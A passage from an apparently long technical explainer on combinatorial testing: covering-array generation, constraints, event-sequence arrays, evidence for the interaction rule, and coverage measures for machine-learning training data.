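1. Write down the four combinations of clothing and lighting.
2. Add the weather. The best choices are dry, rain, rain and dry. They cover every pair, so no new row is necessary.
3. Add the lens, which brings 12 new pairs. In test 1, a clean lens covers three of them. In test 2, a dirty lens covers three more, whereas a clean one would cover only two. In test 3, both choices cover two new pairs, so take the clean lens. In test 4, a dirty lens covers two and a clean one only one.
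4. Ten of the 12 pairs are now covered. The missing ones are "lighting on, lens clean" and "lighting off, lens dirty". No single test can contain both, so add two rows.

| Test | Clothing | Lighting | Weather | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark | Off | Dry | Clean |
| 2 | Dark | On | Rain | Dirty |
| 3 | Reflective | Off | Rain | Clean |
| 4 | Reflective | On | Dry | Dirty |
| 5 | Any | On | Any | Clean |
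| 6 | Any | Off | Any | Dirty |

IPOG leaves the cells marked "any" open so that it can use them if it adds a later factor. The tester can fill those that remain open with any valid values.

The result has six tests, but by the formula five are enough for four factors. IPOG went wrong in test 2, where the dirty lens looked better. With a clean lens in tests 1 to 3 and a dirty one in test 4, only three pairs are missing: the dirty lens with dark clothing, with the lighting off and with rain. A fifth test can contain all three. IPOG cannot find this solution because it never makes a worse choice in one test to get a better result later.

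Forbes and colleagues improved the method by also letting the algorithm choose which row to fill next. In their main comparison, this made the tables about 5% smaller and the program many times faster. But the original IPOG seemed to do better when factors had different numbers of values. Their version breaks ties at random, so repeated runs can produce a smaller table. For strength 5 and 13 two-valued factors, a typical run produced about 112 tests, but the best of many produced 103, a record at the time.

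### Getting closer to the minimum

Greedy algorithms, which always take the best next step, use a large share of their tests to cover the last pairs. In *SeqTG*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran two greedy tools, PICT and Jenny, on 100 random models with 5 to 30 factors. The last 10% of the pairs took about 40% of the tests. By then the missing pairs are scattered, so few of them fit into the same test.

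One method uses PICT to cover the easy pairs and then covers the rest with integer linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with whole-number choices. For each new test, the solver chooses the values that cover the missing pairs with the greatest total weight, giving more weight to pairs of factors with many values. A final step removes redundant tests. The method ranked first for compactness in 94% of the models without constraints and 99% of those with many constraints. Each new test is the best possible at that point, but this does not guarantee the smallest table overall. Solving for the whole table at once does guarantee it, but was infeasible for most models with more than about 20 factors.

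Proving that a table cannot be smaller can take a lot of work. For triples of 17 to 20 two-valued factors, mathematicians had known since 1993 that 18 tests were enough, but not whether 17 would do. Hiess and Kampel settled the question by looking at how balanced such a table must be. In a table for 17 factors, the tests in which any given factor is on must cover every pair of the other 16 factors, which takes at least eight tests by the formula for pairs. The same applies to the tests in which it is off. In a table of 17 tests, every factor must therefore be on in either eight or nine tests.

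This left only nearly balanced tables to search. The search still took almost 512 days on a single processor thread. It found no table of 17 tests for 17 factors, so the minimum is 18 tests. The same halving argument shows that strength 4 with 18 factors takes at least 36 tests, and a table of that size already existed. These results show that testers don't need to look for smaller tables in these five cases.

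### Constraints

A generator has to apply the constraints while it builds the table, because removing impossible tests afterwards also removes the valid combinations they covered. The NIST guide illustrates this with a program that must run on three operating systems and two browsers, among other settings. Ten tests cover all pairs, but two of them combine Internet Explorer with a system that does not support it. One of these two is also the only test that combines Linux with version 6 of the internet protocol, so deleting it leaves that pair untested. With the constraint specified from the start, ACTS covered all the remaining pairs in nine tests.

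Some constraints follow from others. If rain always makes the road wet and a wet road always has reflections, then rain without reflections is impossible, even if that rule isn't written down. A generator without the implied rule would keep searching for a test that cannot exist. Serra and colleagues therefore derive all implied constraints before they start generating tests.

Constraints can make the table smaller or larger. Suppose a monitor has three sensors, each working or failed, and the tester rules out two failures at once. Three tests are enough, each with a different sensor failed, compared with four without the constraint. If day or night is added as a fourth factor, each sensor's failure must be tested once by day and once by night. Because no test can include two failed sensors, the minimum rises to six, compared with five without the constraint.

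The effect can reverse as the tester forbids more pairs. In another example by Serra and colleagues, five two-valued factors need six tests with zero or one forbidden pair, five with two, and six with three. Each forbidden pair leaves one fewer pair to cover, but it also makes the remaining pairs harder to combine in the same tests.

Serra and colleagues also present what they describe as the first exact algorithm based on integer programming for models with forbidden pairs. It starts from the known minimum table size for the same problem without constraints. If a valid table of that size exists, the algorithm tries smaller sizes until it proves that no smaller table is possible. Otherwise, it tries larger sizes. They conjecture that there is always a smallest table in which each unconstrained factor is on and off equally often, or as nearly as possible, and one version of their search uses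 this to run faster. The work applies to two-valued factors and pairs, so it would not handle the Bosch model, which has factors with three, four and five values.

Yang and colleagues also let a team specify combinations that must occur in at least one test, the opposite of a constraint. A team could use this for a specific danger from the hazard analysis, such as a child in dark clothes on a wet road at night, even if the rest of the table covers only pairs. The program puts compatible required combinations into the same test where it can.

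### Mixed strength and existing tests

The strength can differ between factors. If experts suspect that rain, the state of the road and the time of day jointly affect a monitor, they can cover every combination of values for these three factors and only pairs elsewhere. In the Bosch model, these factors have 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 combinations, so the table needs at least 40 tests. Covering every triple in the whole model took 73 tests. Choosing which factors get the higher strength relies on expert judgement, and the tests may miss triples outside the chosen group.

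Ukai and colleagues build such tables by generating a separate covering array for each group of factors and then joining their rows so that the interactions between groups also occur. If the arrays for the groups have a higher strength than the join, the result has mixed strength. The method reduced generation time by 13 to 96%, depending on the case, but added some tests. It would suit projects in which different experts describe different parts of the scene.

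Most generators can also start from existing tests. They mark the interactions those tests already cover and add tests for the rest. PICT added 15 scenarios to Bosch's eight old ones, for a total of 23, only two more than it needed from scratch.

If the team later adds a factor and can rerun the old tests with new settings, the generator can assign the factor a value in each existing row, as in IPOG's horizontal growth, and may need few extra rows. Recordings cannot be changed this way, so covering more values requires new rows, such as the 63 Bosch needed for road friction.

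### Tools and ready-made tables

ACTS and PICT are the best-known free generators. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* also lists AETG, an older greedy tool, and CASA, which starts with a rough table and improves it by simulated annealing. This search method sometimes accepts a worse table to avoid getting stuck. Ukai and colleagues found that ACTS did well on speed and test set size but gave users only basic ways to write constraints. PICT was more flexible, but slow when the constraints were complex.

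If every factor in a model has the same number of values, a tester may be able to download a covering array from NIST instead of generating one. NIST's arrays were made with the improved algorithm by Forbes and colleagues. The mathematician Charles Colbourn maintains tables of the smallest known array sizes, which go up to strength 6, 25 values and 10,000 factors, according to *Existence of 3 anti-cocircular truncated Möbius planes* (2025). A tester can compare a generated array with these sizes to see how much smaller it might be made.

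### When the order of events matters

A covering array does not specify the order of events, but a monitor that reads signals over time might detect a leak that starts before a sensor freezes and miss one that starts afterwards. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* explains that in failure reports involving sequences, the failure generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, not on whether it came immediately before.

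A sequence covering array is a set of orderings of n events in which any t of the events occur in every possible order, possibly with other events in between. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues introduced these arrays to software testing in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (2012). They believed the idea was new, but *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024) traces it to work by Spencer in the 1970s.

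For t = 2, two tests are enough for any number of events. The first test can put the events in any order, and the second reverses that order, so every pair of events appears in both orders.

For t = 3, at least six tests are necessary, because three events have 3! = 6 possible orders and each test contains only one of them. With four events, a, b, c and d, six are also enough:

adbc, bacd, bdca, cabd, cdba, dacb

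If we ignore d, these sequences read abc, bac, bca, cab, cba and acb, which are all six orders of the other three events. Ignoring a, b or c likewise leaves all six orders of the remaining three.

For more events, Kuhn and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It generates many random orderings, picks the one that contains the most new sequences of t events, and then adds its reverse. The reverse always contributes equally many new sequences. Since the algorithm adds tests in such pairs, a sequence is new only if its mirror image is also new. The resulting sizes are:

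| Events | Tests for t = 3 | Tests for t = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 29 |
| 10 | 14 | 72 |
| 20 | 22 | 134 |
| 40 | 32 | 198 |
| 80 | 42 | 264 |

Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orderings, so 14 tests are a tiny fraction of them. As with ordinary covering arrays, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of events. Smaller test sets may be possible, and NIST notes that others have since improved on the algorithm.

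Kuhn and colleagues developed the method for a mission-critical system in which a laptop worked with five peripheral devices, some of which could fail if a partner device was not present at startup. The procedure had eight steps, which could be done in about 7,000 valid orders worth distinguishing, and someone had to connect the devices by hand for each test. The team had previously used Latin squares, tables in which each event occurs once in every row and column. For four events, a Latin square of four tests covered every pair in both orders but only half of the three-event sequences.

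They replaced it with a 12-test array for seven of the steps, which they adapted by hand because some orderings were impossible. For example, a scan could not run before the application was open. The final plan had 19 tests and revealed several errors that no two-event sequence could explain, so testing one ordering and its reverse would not have been enough to find them. The paper omits the number of errors and, for confidentiality, a detailed description of the system.

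These arrays guarantee the order of events but not the time between them. If a monitor uses only the last minute of signals, its input may never contain both of two events that the test places ten minutes apart. A tester would have to keep the events within the monitor's time window or treat the interval as another factor. In the basic version, each event happens exactly once per test, so the tester would have to count a sensor's failure, recovery and second failure as separate events.

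In 2022, NIST extended the idea from single events to combinations of input values, for systems whose response depends on what happened earlier. The tests must then include, for example, "high load and low pressure" followed at some later point by "normal load and a frozen sensor". One simple way to place every interaction both before and after every other is to run a whole covering array twice in a row without resetting the monitor. For a model the size of the Android example, covering pairs this way would take 58 steps. If the monitor has a short memory, though, many of these interactions will again be too far apart to affect each other.

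## Why testing small combinations finds faults, and when it does not

A covering array of strength 2 or 3 leaves out nearly all full combinations of values, so it is useful only if just a few conditions together are enough to trigger most faults. This is usually true of ordinary software, and the main evidence is a set of failure reports that researchers at NIST and NASA analysed between 1999 and 2004. Trained models are a harder case because they work differently from the programs in those reports.

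### Counting the conditions behind a failure

Researchers counted the conditions needed to reproduce each failure in a set of software failure reports. For example, a medical ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. This failure needs two conditions, so tests that cover every pair of values can find it.

The first large collection covered 15 years of US medical device recalls. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that only 109 of the 342 software-related recalls had enough information to count the conditions needed to trigger the failure. Three of the 109 needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. A second study used the bug databases of early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn and colleagues then analysed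 329 error reports from a large scientific data system that NASA was still developing.

The NIST guide by Kuhn and colleagues combines these results with two later studies, one of network security software and one of TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance program. The table shows the percentage of failures that need no more than a given number of factors (a dash means the guide gives no figure):

| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
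|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | – | – |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | – | – |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | – |
| TCAS | – | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | – |

Researchers planted the faults in the TCAS program, whereas those in the others arose naturally. The guide also reports on 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, of which 93% needed one factor to trigger them and none needed more than three. Kacker and Kuhn state in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that no reported failure has involved more than six factors.

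Some of these counts may be too high, because the researchers assumed that a condition mattered whenever a browser or server report left this unclear. But complex failures may also be missing from the data. More than two thirds of the medical recalls were excluded for lack of detail, and a failure that nobody could diagnose may well be a complicated one. Complex failures also happen less often, so users will take much longer to report them. If every factor has four equally likely values, a particular one-factor failure occurs in a quarter of uses and a particular six-factor failure in one of 4,096. An early NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

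Bugs that are hard to reproduce seem to need more factors to trigger them. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number*, studied "Mandelbugs", whose triggers include indirect factors such as the state of the surrounding system. Combinatorial tests can find these bugs, but only if those indirect factors are present during the test.

The pattern may arise because programs rarely branch on many variables at once. The NIST guide counts the variables in 7,685 "if" and "while" statements from avionics software. About 74% have one variable, 94% have at most two and 99% have at most four, although one statement has 19. If a fault is in code that runs only when two variables have particular values, a test with those two values will reach it.

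### The interaction rule

One or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST also uses the name for a conclusion about testing that follows logically from two assumptions. The first is that every fault has a trigger of at most t factor values. The second is that the system fails whenever a test contains those values, whatever the other factors are. A covering array of strength t contains every combination of t factor values, so each fault will be triggered by at least one of the array's tests.

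Testing small combinations finds a fault only if the input model includes the values that trigger it. An array whose lowest sun height is 10 degrees will miss the glare fault, which occurs between 4 and 8 degrees. Nothing else in the test may hide the failure, and the oracle, the means of checking whether an output is correct, must detect it. Kuhn and colleagues add that the software must not depend on complex sequences of events.

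The logic also doesn't determine how large t should be. To be sure that no fault needs more than four factors, a tester would have to know all the faults already. One approach, suggested in the 2004 paper, is to check how many factors it took to cause failures in similar systems and add a margin. If failures in some class of applications have never needed more than four factors, testers could cover all combinations of five.

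But the share of faults that pairwise testing finds varies a lot. Testing all pairs would have caught 97% of the medical device failures but only 53% of the planted TCAS faults. The share can also vary within a single system. In the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, testing pairs of input values revealed over 80% of the bugs that produced a wrong plan or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and its interfaces.

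Nor can testers simply raise the strength until they stop finding new failures. NIST once ran 36,626 tests of how web browsers handle events such as clicks and key presses, covering every combination of the chosen values. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, compare this with smaller covering arrays:

| Strength | Tests | Failures found |
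|---|---|---|
| 2 | 702 | 27 |
| 3 | 1,342 | 27 |
| 4 | 1,818 | 72 |
| 5 | 2,742 | 72 |
| 6 | 4,227 | 72 |

Testing at strength 4 found all 72 failures with only 5% of the tests. But strength 3 found no failures that strength 2 had missed, and a tester who stopped there for that reason would have missed 45 of the 72.

The data don't clearly show whether faults also become more complex over time, as testing removes the simple ones. The medical devices were already on the market, yet their failures needed fewer conditions than those of the unfinished browser. But the network security products were also in use, and their failures were among the most complex.

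### The test of a nuclear plant sensor

Nuclear plants often have several copies of a safety device, and a software fault could make all the copies fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts two ways to rule this out. One is to use devices with different designs. The other is to test every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of device states, and to check every output. *Specification of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study* (Elks, Deloglos and colleagues, 2018) explains why this testing is impractical. A program with two modes and six 16-bit variables has 2 × 65,536^6 states, or about 1.6 × 10^29. At a billion tests per second, testing them all would take about five trillion years.

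The team, from Virginia Commonwealth University, worked with NIST on a project for Idaho National Laboratory to test whether covering arrays could provide comparable evidence. *Realization of an Automated T-way Combinatorial Software Testing Approach* (Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues, June 2019) states that covering all six-way combinations can lead to finding all the bugs in a program. Their September 2019 report, *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study for Software*, claims only a significant reduction in defects, which is closer to what the data support.

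Researchers tested an air pressure sensor running software that had been used for years in a drone's autopilot. One function converts raw readings into a pressure, and another smooths the result with a Kalman filter, a standard method for reducing noise. For each input, they chose typical and extreme values, such as zero and the largest number the format can hold. They ran the tests on the device itself, and each took about 0.4 seconds.

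| Strength | Pressure: tests | Pressure: failed | Filter: tests | Filter: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 0 | 48 | 6 |
| 3 | 76 | 0 | 316 | 40 |
| 4 | 285 | 0 | 1,608 | 219 |
| 5 | 870 | 0 | 7,776 | 1,921 |
| 6 | 2,411 | 0 | – | – |

The filter failed because its code did not check for division by zero or for numbers too large to represent. The 48 pairwise tests revealed both defects. The 7,776 tests at strength 5 covered every combination of the filter's five inputs with six values each (6^5) and revealed no others.

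This agrees with the interaction rule but is a weak test of it. A quarter of the filter's combinations failed, so ten chosen at random would have had a 94% chance of including at least one failure. Finding faults this common doesn't require a covering array. The team had about 42 versions of the code with planted faults but had not yet run the tests on them. Doing so would have shown what the method misses.

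The oracle was also weaker than the results suggest. It recalculated the expected output with a formula from the requirements. In all six failed pairwise tests, the expected value matched the actual one, and both were either infinity or "not a number". Apparently the tool marked these tests as failed only because such results are not valid numbers. If the formula had produced an ordinary but wrong number, the tests would have passed.

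The third defect shows this even more clearly. The pressure function accepted raw readings above the sensor's maximum of 16,777,215. The engineers found the defect because every test with such a reading passed when they had expected it to fail. A single out-of-range reading triggers the defect, so any test that included one would have exposed it.

### Random tests of the same size

Random tests also contain many small combinations, and they are much easier to generate. N random tests contain a given interaction of t factors with probability 1 − (1 − v^−t)^N, where v is the number of values per factor. This follows from the reasoning behind the upper limit on array sizes. The pedestrian monitor has four factors with three values each, so nine random tests contain a given pair of values with probability 1 − (8/9)^9, or about 65%. On average, they cover about 35 of the 54 pairs, while the nine-row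 array covers all of them.

The gap is smaller in larger models. The NIST guide compares arrays from the ACTS tool with random tests, here for factors with four values:

| Factors | Strength | Tests in array | Coverage of as many random tests | Random tests for full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 30 | 86% | 145 |
| 10 | 3 | 151 | 90% | 914 |
| 10 | 4 | 657 | 93% | 2,256 |
| 25 | 2 | 39 | 92% | 120 |
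| 25 | 3 | 233 | 97% | 790 |
| 25 | 4 | 1,320 | 99% | 3,520 |

As the number of factors grows, the array needs more rows, but the chance that one random test contains a given interaction stays the same. A random set as large as the array therefore covers a growing share of the interactions. Covering the last few takes many more random tests, and in most of the guide's examples full coverage takes two to six times as many random tests as the array has rows.

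Critics have questioned the whole method. In *Pairwise Testing*, Bach and Schroeder (2004) argued that covering pairs does not help testers who choose the wrong values or cannot recognise a wrong result, and that it gives too little weight to the combinations users meet most often. In *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2012) proved that random testing approaches the effectiveness of combinatorial testing as the number of factors grows, but showed that random testing can do arbitrarily worse when there are constraints between the factors.

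A covering array can do slightly worse than random tests on complex faults, because it is built to fit as many new pairs as possible into few tests, which doesn't necessarily help cover larger combinations. In one of the guide's examples, a pairwise array covered 43% of the four-way combinations and 22% of the five-way ones, while the same number of random tests covered 50% and 31%.

NIST saw this effect when it searched for configurations that deadlock a simulated computer network. With 28 tests, the pairwise array found no deadlocks, while random sets found 0.25 to 0.75 on average, depending on the amount of traffic. With 752 tests, the array of strength 4 found 14 deadlocks and the random sets found 10 to 13. Between 1.3 and 1.8% of these random tests ended in a deadlock, which implies more than 400,000 dangerous configurations among the 31 million possible. Kuhn and colleagues instead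 treat the 14 as the only ones and conclude that an accidental deadlock is very unlikely. As with the Idaho filter, the faults were too common for the comparison to show what an array does best.

Kuhn and colleagues reply to the critics that a system usually contains several faults. If the model with ten factors has five independent two-factor faults, the 30 random tests have an 86% chance of hitting any given one, but only a 48% chance of hitting all five. The guide reports that earlier comparisons found combinatorial testing more effective than random testing for most problems and no different for the rest. It recommends covering arrays if both methods cost the same. For systems with very many factors, it suggests that testers could start with random tests, measure which combinations are missing and add tests to cover them.

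Later evidence mostly supports this. In *An Empirical Comparison of Combinatorial Testing, Random Testing and Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), Wu and colleagues ran all three methods on nine real programs and found combinatorial testing at least as good as the other two in 98% of the scenarios. The differences were significant mainly for faults that few inputs trigger. When the tester did not know the constraints of a highly constrained program, combinatorial testing lost much of its advantage.

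*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* examined whether coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests finds, using 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects. The share of value combinations that a set contained was a valid predictor, which is useful for judging existing test runs, whatever method produced the tests. However, all eight projects were conventional software.

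### Does the rule apply to trained models?

On its *Autonomous Systems* page, NIST argues that testing every combination of five to seven factors can provide high assurance for self-driving cars too, since all or nearly all failures involve at most six. It describes the fatal crash into a white truck as a combination of four factors. The bird classifier described earlier also did worst on combinations of two conditions, the kind of bird and the background.

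These examples show that people can often describe a model's failure in a few words, but the conditions they name may not be enough to reproduce it. A camera might miss one white truck against a bright sky and detect the next one, because of a reflection or a road sign that nobody listed. The failure studies counted conditions that reliably made a program fail, and trained models may have few failures of that kind.

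The explanation from branches does not carry over to neural networks either, because a network adds up contributions from many inputs at every step, so a wrong answer can come from many small effects. Suppose each of ten bad conditions slightly lowers a monitor's score, and the monitor misses the danger only when at least nine of them hold at once. Eight conditions are not enough to cause a miss, so guaranteeing that the tests find it requires strength 9. With two values per factor, that takes at least 512 tests, half of the 1,024 possible combinations.

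Adding one test with all ten bad conditions would find this particular fault. But the tester has to know which value of each factor is the bad one, and that can depend on the other factors, as it did with the reflective jacket in the night-time braking tests.

When errors are a matter of degree, the number of factors in a fault depends on the limit the tester sets for a pass. In those tests, with the reflective jacket, the Mazda slowed by an average of 53%, 58% and 62% under the three lighting levels, from darkest to brightest. If the car must slow by at least 50% to pass, the jacket never causes a failure. If the limit is 60%, the car fails in the two darker conditions, so the fault needs two factors, clothing and lighting. At 70%, it fails under all three, so clothing alone is enough. A count from one project may therefore not apply to another with a different limit.

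The direct evidence on trained models is mixed. In Wan and Wang's experiments with models that read images and text, the tables built to cover pairs found little more than half of the vulnerable questions. Combinatorial testing looks better in experiments on driving systems. In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) compared covering arrays with random tests and with search-based testing, in which an algorithm uses earlier results to look for more dangerous tests. All three methods revealed faulty behaviour. At strength 3, the covering arrays could find all the types of fault on the researchers' list, which random and search-based testing did not do in every experiment.

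NIST also lists a study by Birkemeyer, Pett and colleagues (2022), who tested driver-assistance systems with planted faults. Choosing scenarios by the interactions they cover greatly reduced the number of tests and still found about as many of the faults. Both results are encouraging for finding different kinds of failure on a limited budget. But a driving system includes a lot of conventional control code, so its failures may follow the interaction rule even if those of a neural network inside it do not. Finding every type of fault on a list is also easier than finding every combination of conditions in which a monitor misses a danger.

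*Comparing two systematic approaches for testing automated driving* explains that combinatorial testing looks for harmful combinations of values that the tester has chosen in advance, while search-based testing looks for the harmful values themselves. This gives search-based testing an advantage for trained models. A search could move the sun from 10 degrees towards 6 if the monitor's score got worse along the way, and so find the glare fault that the array missed, but it may also spend all its time on one kind of failure. The two methods can be combined, as Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) did when they used covering arrays and a search for violated requirements to test a simulated vehicle with machine-learning components.

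Testers who use covering arrays on a monitor still have to choose a strength. *Analysing experimental results* applies the approach of the original failure studies to two automatic emergency braking systems, analysing crashes found by a search to see how many parameters a crash requires. A team could do the same with the known misses of its own monitor or of similar ones, repeating each miss while varying the other factors to see which conditions it needs.

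## Measuring which combinations the data contain

Before they have a test plan, developers usually have data such as training examples, recordings from similar sites and tests of an earlier version. With an input model, they can measure which combinations of conditions these data contain without running the monitor. They can then see which combinations are missing from the training data and which have not been tested.

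### Combinatorial coverage

Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible interactions of strength t that a dataset contains. Let D_t be the set of interactions that occur in dataset D, and U_t the set of all interactions that the constraints allow. Then

CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

where the bars stand for the number of elements in a set. A covering array of strength t has a coverage of 1.

Lanus and Freeman illustrate the formula with four animals:

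| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

Three two-valued factors have 12 interactions of strength 2. The table contains ten of them, so CC_2 = 10/12 = 0.83. The missing two are "hair, no live birth" and "no live birth, ocean". Both exist in nature, since the platypus has hair and lays eggs, and many ocean fish lay eggs. At strength 3, the table contains four of eight combinations, so coverage drops to 0.5.

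Large test sets can also miss combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) describes nearly 7,500 tests for a NASA spacecraft, which engineers wrote without using a covering array and which missed some pairs of values. At the train manufacturer Bombardier Transportation, hand-written tests covered an average of 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations.

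A high average can also hide a pair of factors with poor coverage. In an example by Kuhn and colleagues, a test set for four two-valued factors, a to d, contains 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. Coverage is 100% for two of the six pairs of factors and 75% for three, but only 50% for the pair b and c. Kuhn and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the minimum coverage as well as the average.

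The two missing combinations of b and c are 0 with 1 and 1 with 0, so the two factors always have the same value. Suppose b is whether it is dark and c is whether the street lights are on. A model trained on such data could rely on either one and be right every time, and no test drawn from the same data would show which. With more factors, a gap like this barely lowers the average coverage. If there are ten factors with four values each, two factors that always change together leave 12 of the 720 pairs uncovered, so coverage is still 98.3% if the data contain all the others.

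The correct answer, or label, can be one of the factors. The slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman mention a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves that had learned to detect snow instead, because its training pictures lacked combinations such as a husky in snow. For a monitor, the label is whether the condition is dangerous. If every training example with heavy rain is safe, the model may learn that rain means safety.

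### Two sets of aircraft images

Coverage compares a dataset with everything that could occur. To compare two datasets with each other, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined set-difference coverage. If S is the source, where the model was trained, and T is the target, where it will be used, then

SDCC_t(T \ S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

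The numerator is the number of interactions that occur in T but not in S. The result is 0 if the source contains every interaction in the target, and 1 if it contains none of them. Swapping the two datasets generally changes the result.

In *ATTL*, Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues describe a test of the measure on a public collection of 32,000 satellite images from California, each 20 by 20 pixels. The task was to decide whether an image shows an aircraft, and a quarter of the images do. The only recorded metadata was the location, so the researchers computed 12 features from the pixels: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance. They divided each feature into three equal ranges and counted pairs made up of the label and one feature, such as "aircraft, low mean red". With 12 features, three ranges and two labels, there are 72 such pairs.

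| | Southern California | Northern California |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Of these, absent from the other set | 1 (2%) | 8 (12%) |

A neural network trained on the Southern images was 98% accurate on images from the South but only 92.2% accurate on those from the North. A model trained on the Northern images showed no such drop on the Southern ones. This difference is surprising because the Southern set is twice as large. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues conclude in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that set-difference coverage could have predicted the result.

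One pair of datasets is weak evidence for that. The share of missing pairs was bound to be higher in one direction than the other, so even a measure unrelated to accuracy would have had an even chance of predicting the right direction. The missing pairs also can't explain most of the drop in accuracy. The drop amounts to about 630 additional errors, but fewer than 100 Northern images contained a pair that was absent from the South, so those images would account for less than a sixth of the drop even if the model had misclassified all of them. The missing pairs seem instead to reflect a broader difference between the two regions. Because each pair contained the label and only one feature, the comparison also left out combinations of two visual conditions.

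### Retraining on the missing combinations

Set-difference coverage also identifies which interactions are missing, so developers can look for examples of them. Ahamed and colleagues selected every Northern image that contained an interaction absent from the South, added these images to the Southern training data and trained the model again. They used strengths 3 to 5, which gave them between 150 and 879 images. For comparison, they added the same number of Northern images chosen at random. Each figure is the average accuracy of three models on the remaining Northern images:

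| Images added | Chosen by set difference | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 240 | 95.14% | 94.41% |
| 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| 758 | 96.49% | 95.36% |
| 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

Adding the 395 selected images to the training data gave better results than adding 879 random ones, but the two columns come from different test sets, as Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge. Images added to the training data were removed from the test set, so the targeted method also removed the unfamiliar images from its test set, while random selection left most of them in.

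In the last row, the test set for random selection still contained about 808 of the 879 unfamiliar images. If the model got roughly 14% of those wrong, that alone would explain the whole advantage of targeted selection. This is quite possible, given that the original model got 8% of all Northern images wrong. The result in the row with 395 images is harder to explain this way, because the model would have had to get nearly half of the unfamiliar images wrong. Ahamed and colleagues propose a fairer experiment that would keep some examples of each missing interaction in the test set.

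### Rotated digits

Cody and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in 2022. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and then tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 images for each angle. They described each image with four factors:

- the digit itself (ten values)
- whether its shape has a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do (two)
- how much ink it contains (four)
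- which of 25 regions it falls into on a map that places similar images close together

The map came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Cody and colleagues measured set-difference coverage for pairs in both directions. They also split the rotated images into those whose pairs all appeared in the training data and those with at least one pair absent from it.

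| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from test | Test pairs absent from training | Accuracy, familiar pairs only | Accuracy, some unfamiliar pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

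For the digits, accuracy falls steadily as more of the training pairs disappear from the test data. It does not follow the share of test pairs that are new to the model, although a developer would expect that share to matter. The aircraft data from California showed the opposite pattern. Accuracy fell when the model moved from South to North, where only 2% of the training pairs were absent from the test data, and held up from North to South, where 12% were absent.

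The correlation also depends on the choice of factors. It disappeared without the map regions, because the other factors hardly change when a digit is rotated. A team that had listed only these other factors would have found good coverage at every angle even though the model failed.

The comparison within each angle is stronger evidence, since the model and the rotation are the same for both groups. At every angle, the model was less accurate on images with an unfamiliar pair. At 45 degrees, for example, it recognised 49% of the 8,317 familiar images but only 18% of the 1,683 unfamiliar ones. Part of this gap probably comes from including the digit as a factor. If a rotated 4 lands in a region where the training data had only other digits, the pair is unfamiliar and the model is likely to give the wrong answer. The method is therefore more useful for assembling a difficult test set from labelled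 images than for judging a new input whose label is unknown.

The model also did badly on images that contained only pairs it had seen in training. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images were of this kind, and the model recognised 21% of them, about twice as many as it would have by guessing.

In one of two further experiments on training, a model trained on digits rotated by 15 degrees was compared with a model trained on digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both reached 99% accuracy at 15 degrees. On 30,000 images rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the second model was right about 85% of the time and the first about 73%. Of these images, 232 contained pairs missing from the second model's training data, compared with 1,337 for the first. Cody and colleagues attribute the second model's higher accuracy to its broader coverage, but it also had 3,000 more training images, and a third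 of the test images were rotated by 30 degrees, an angle it had trained on.

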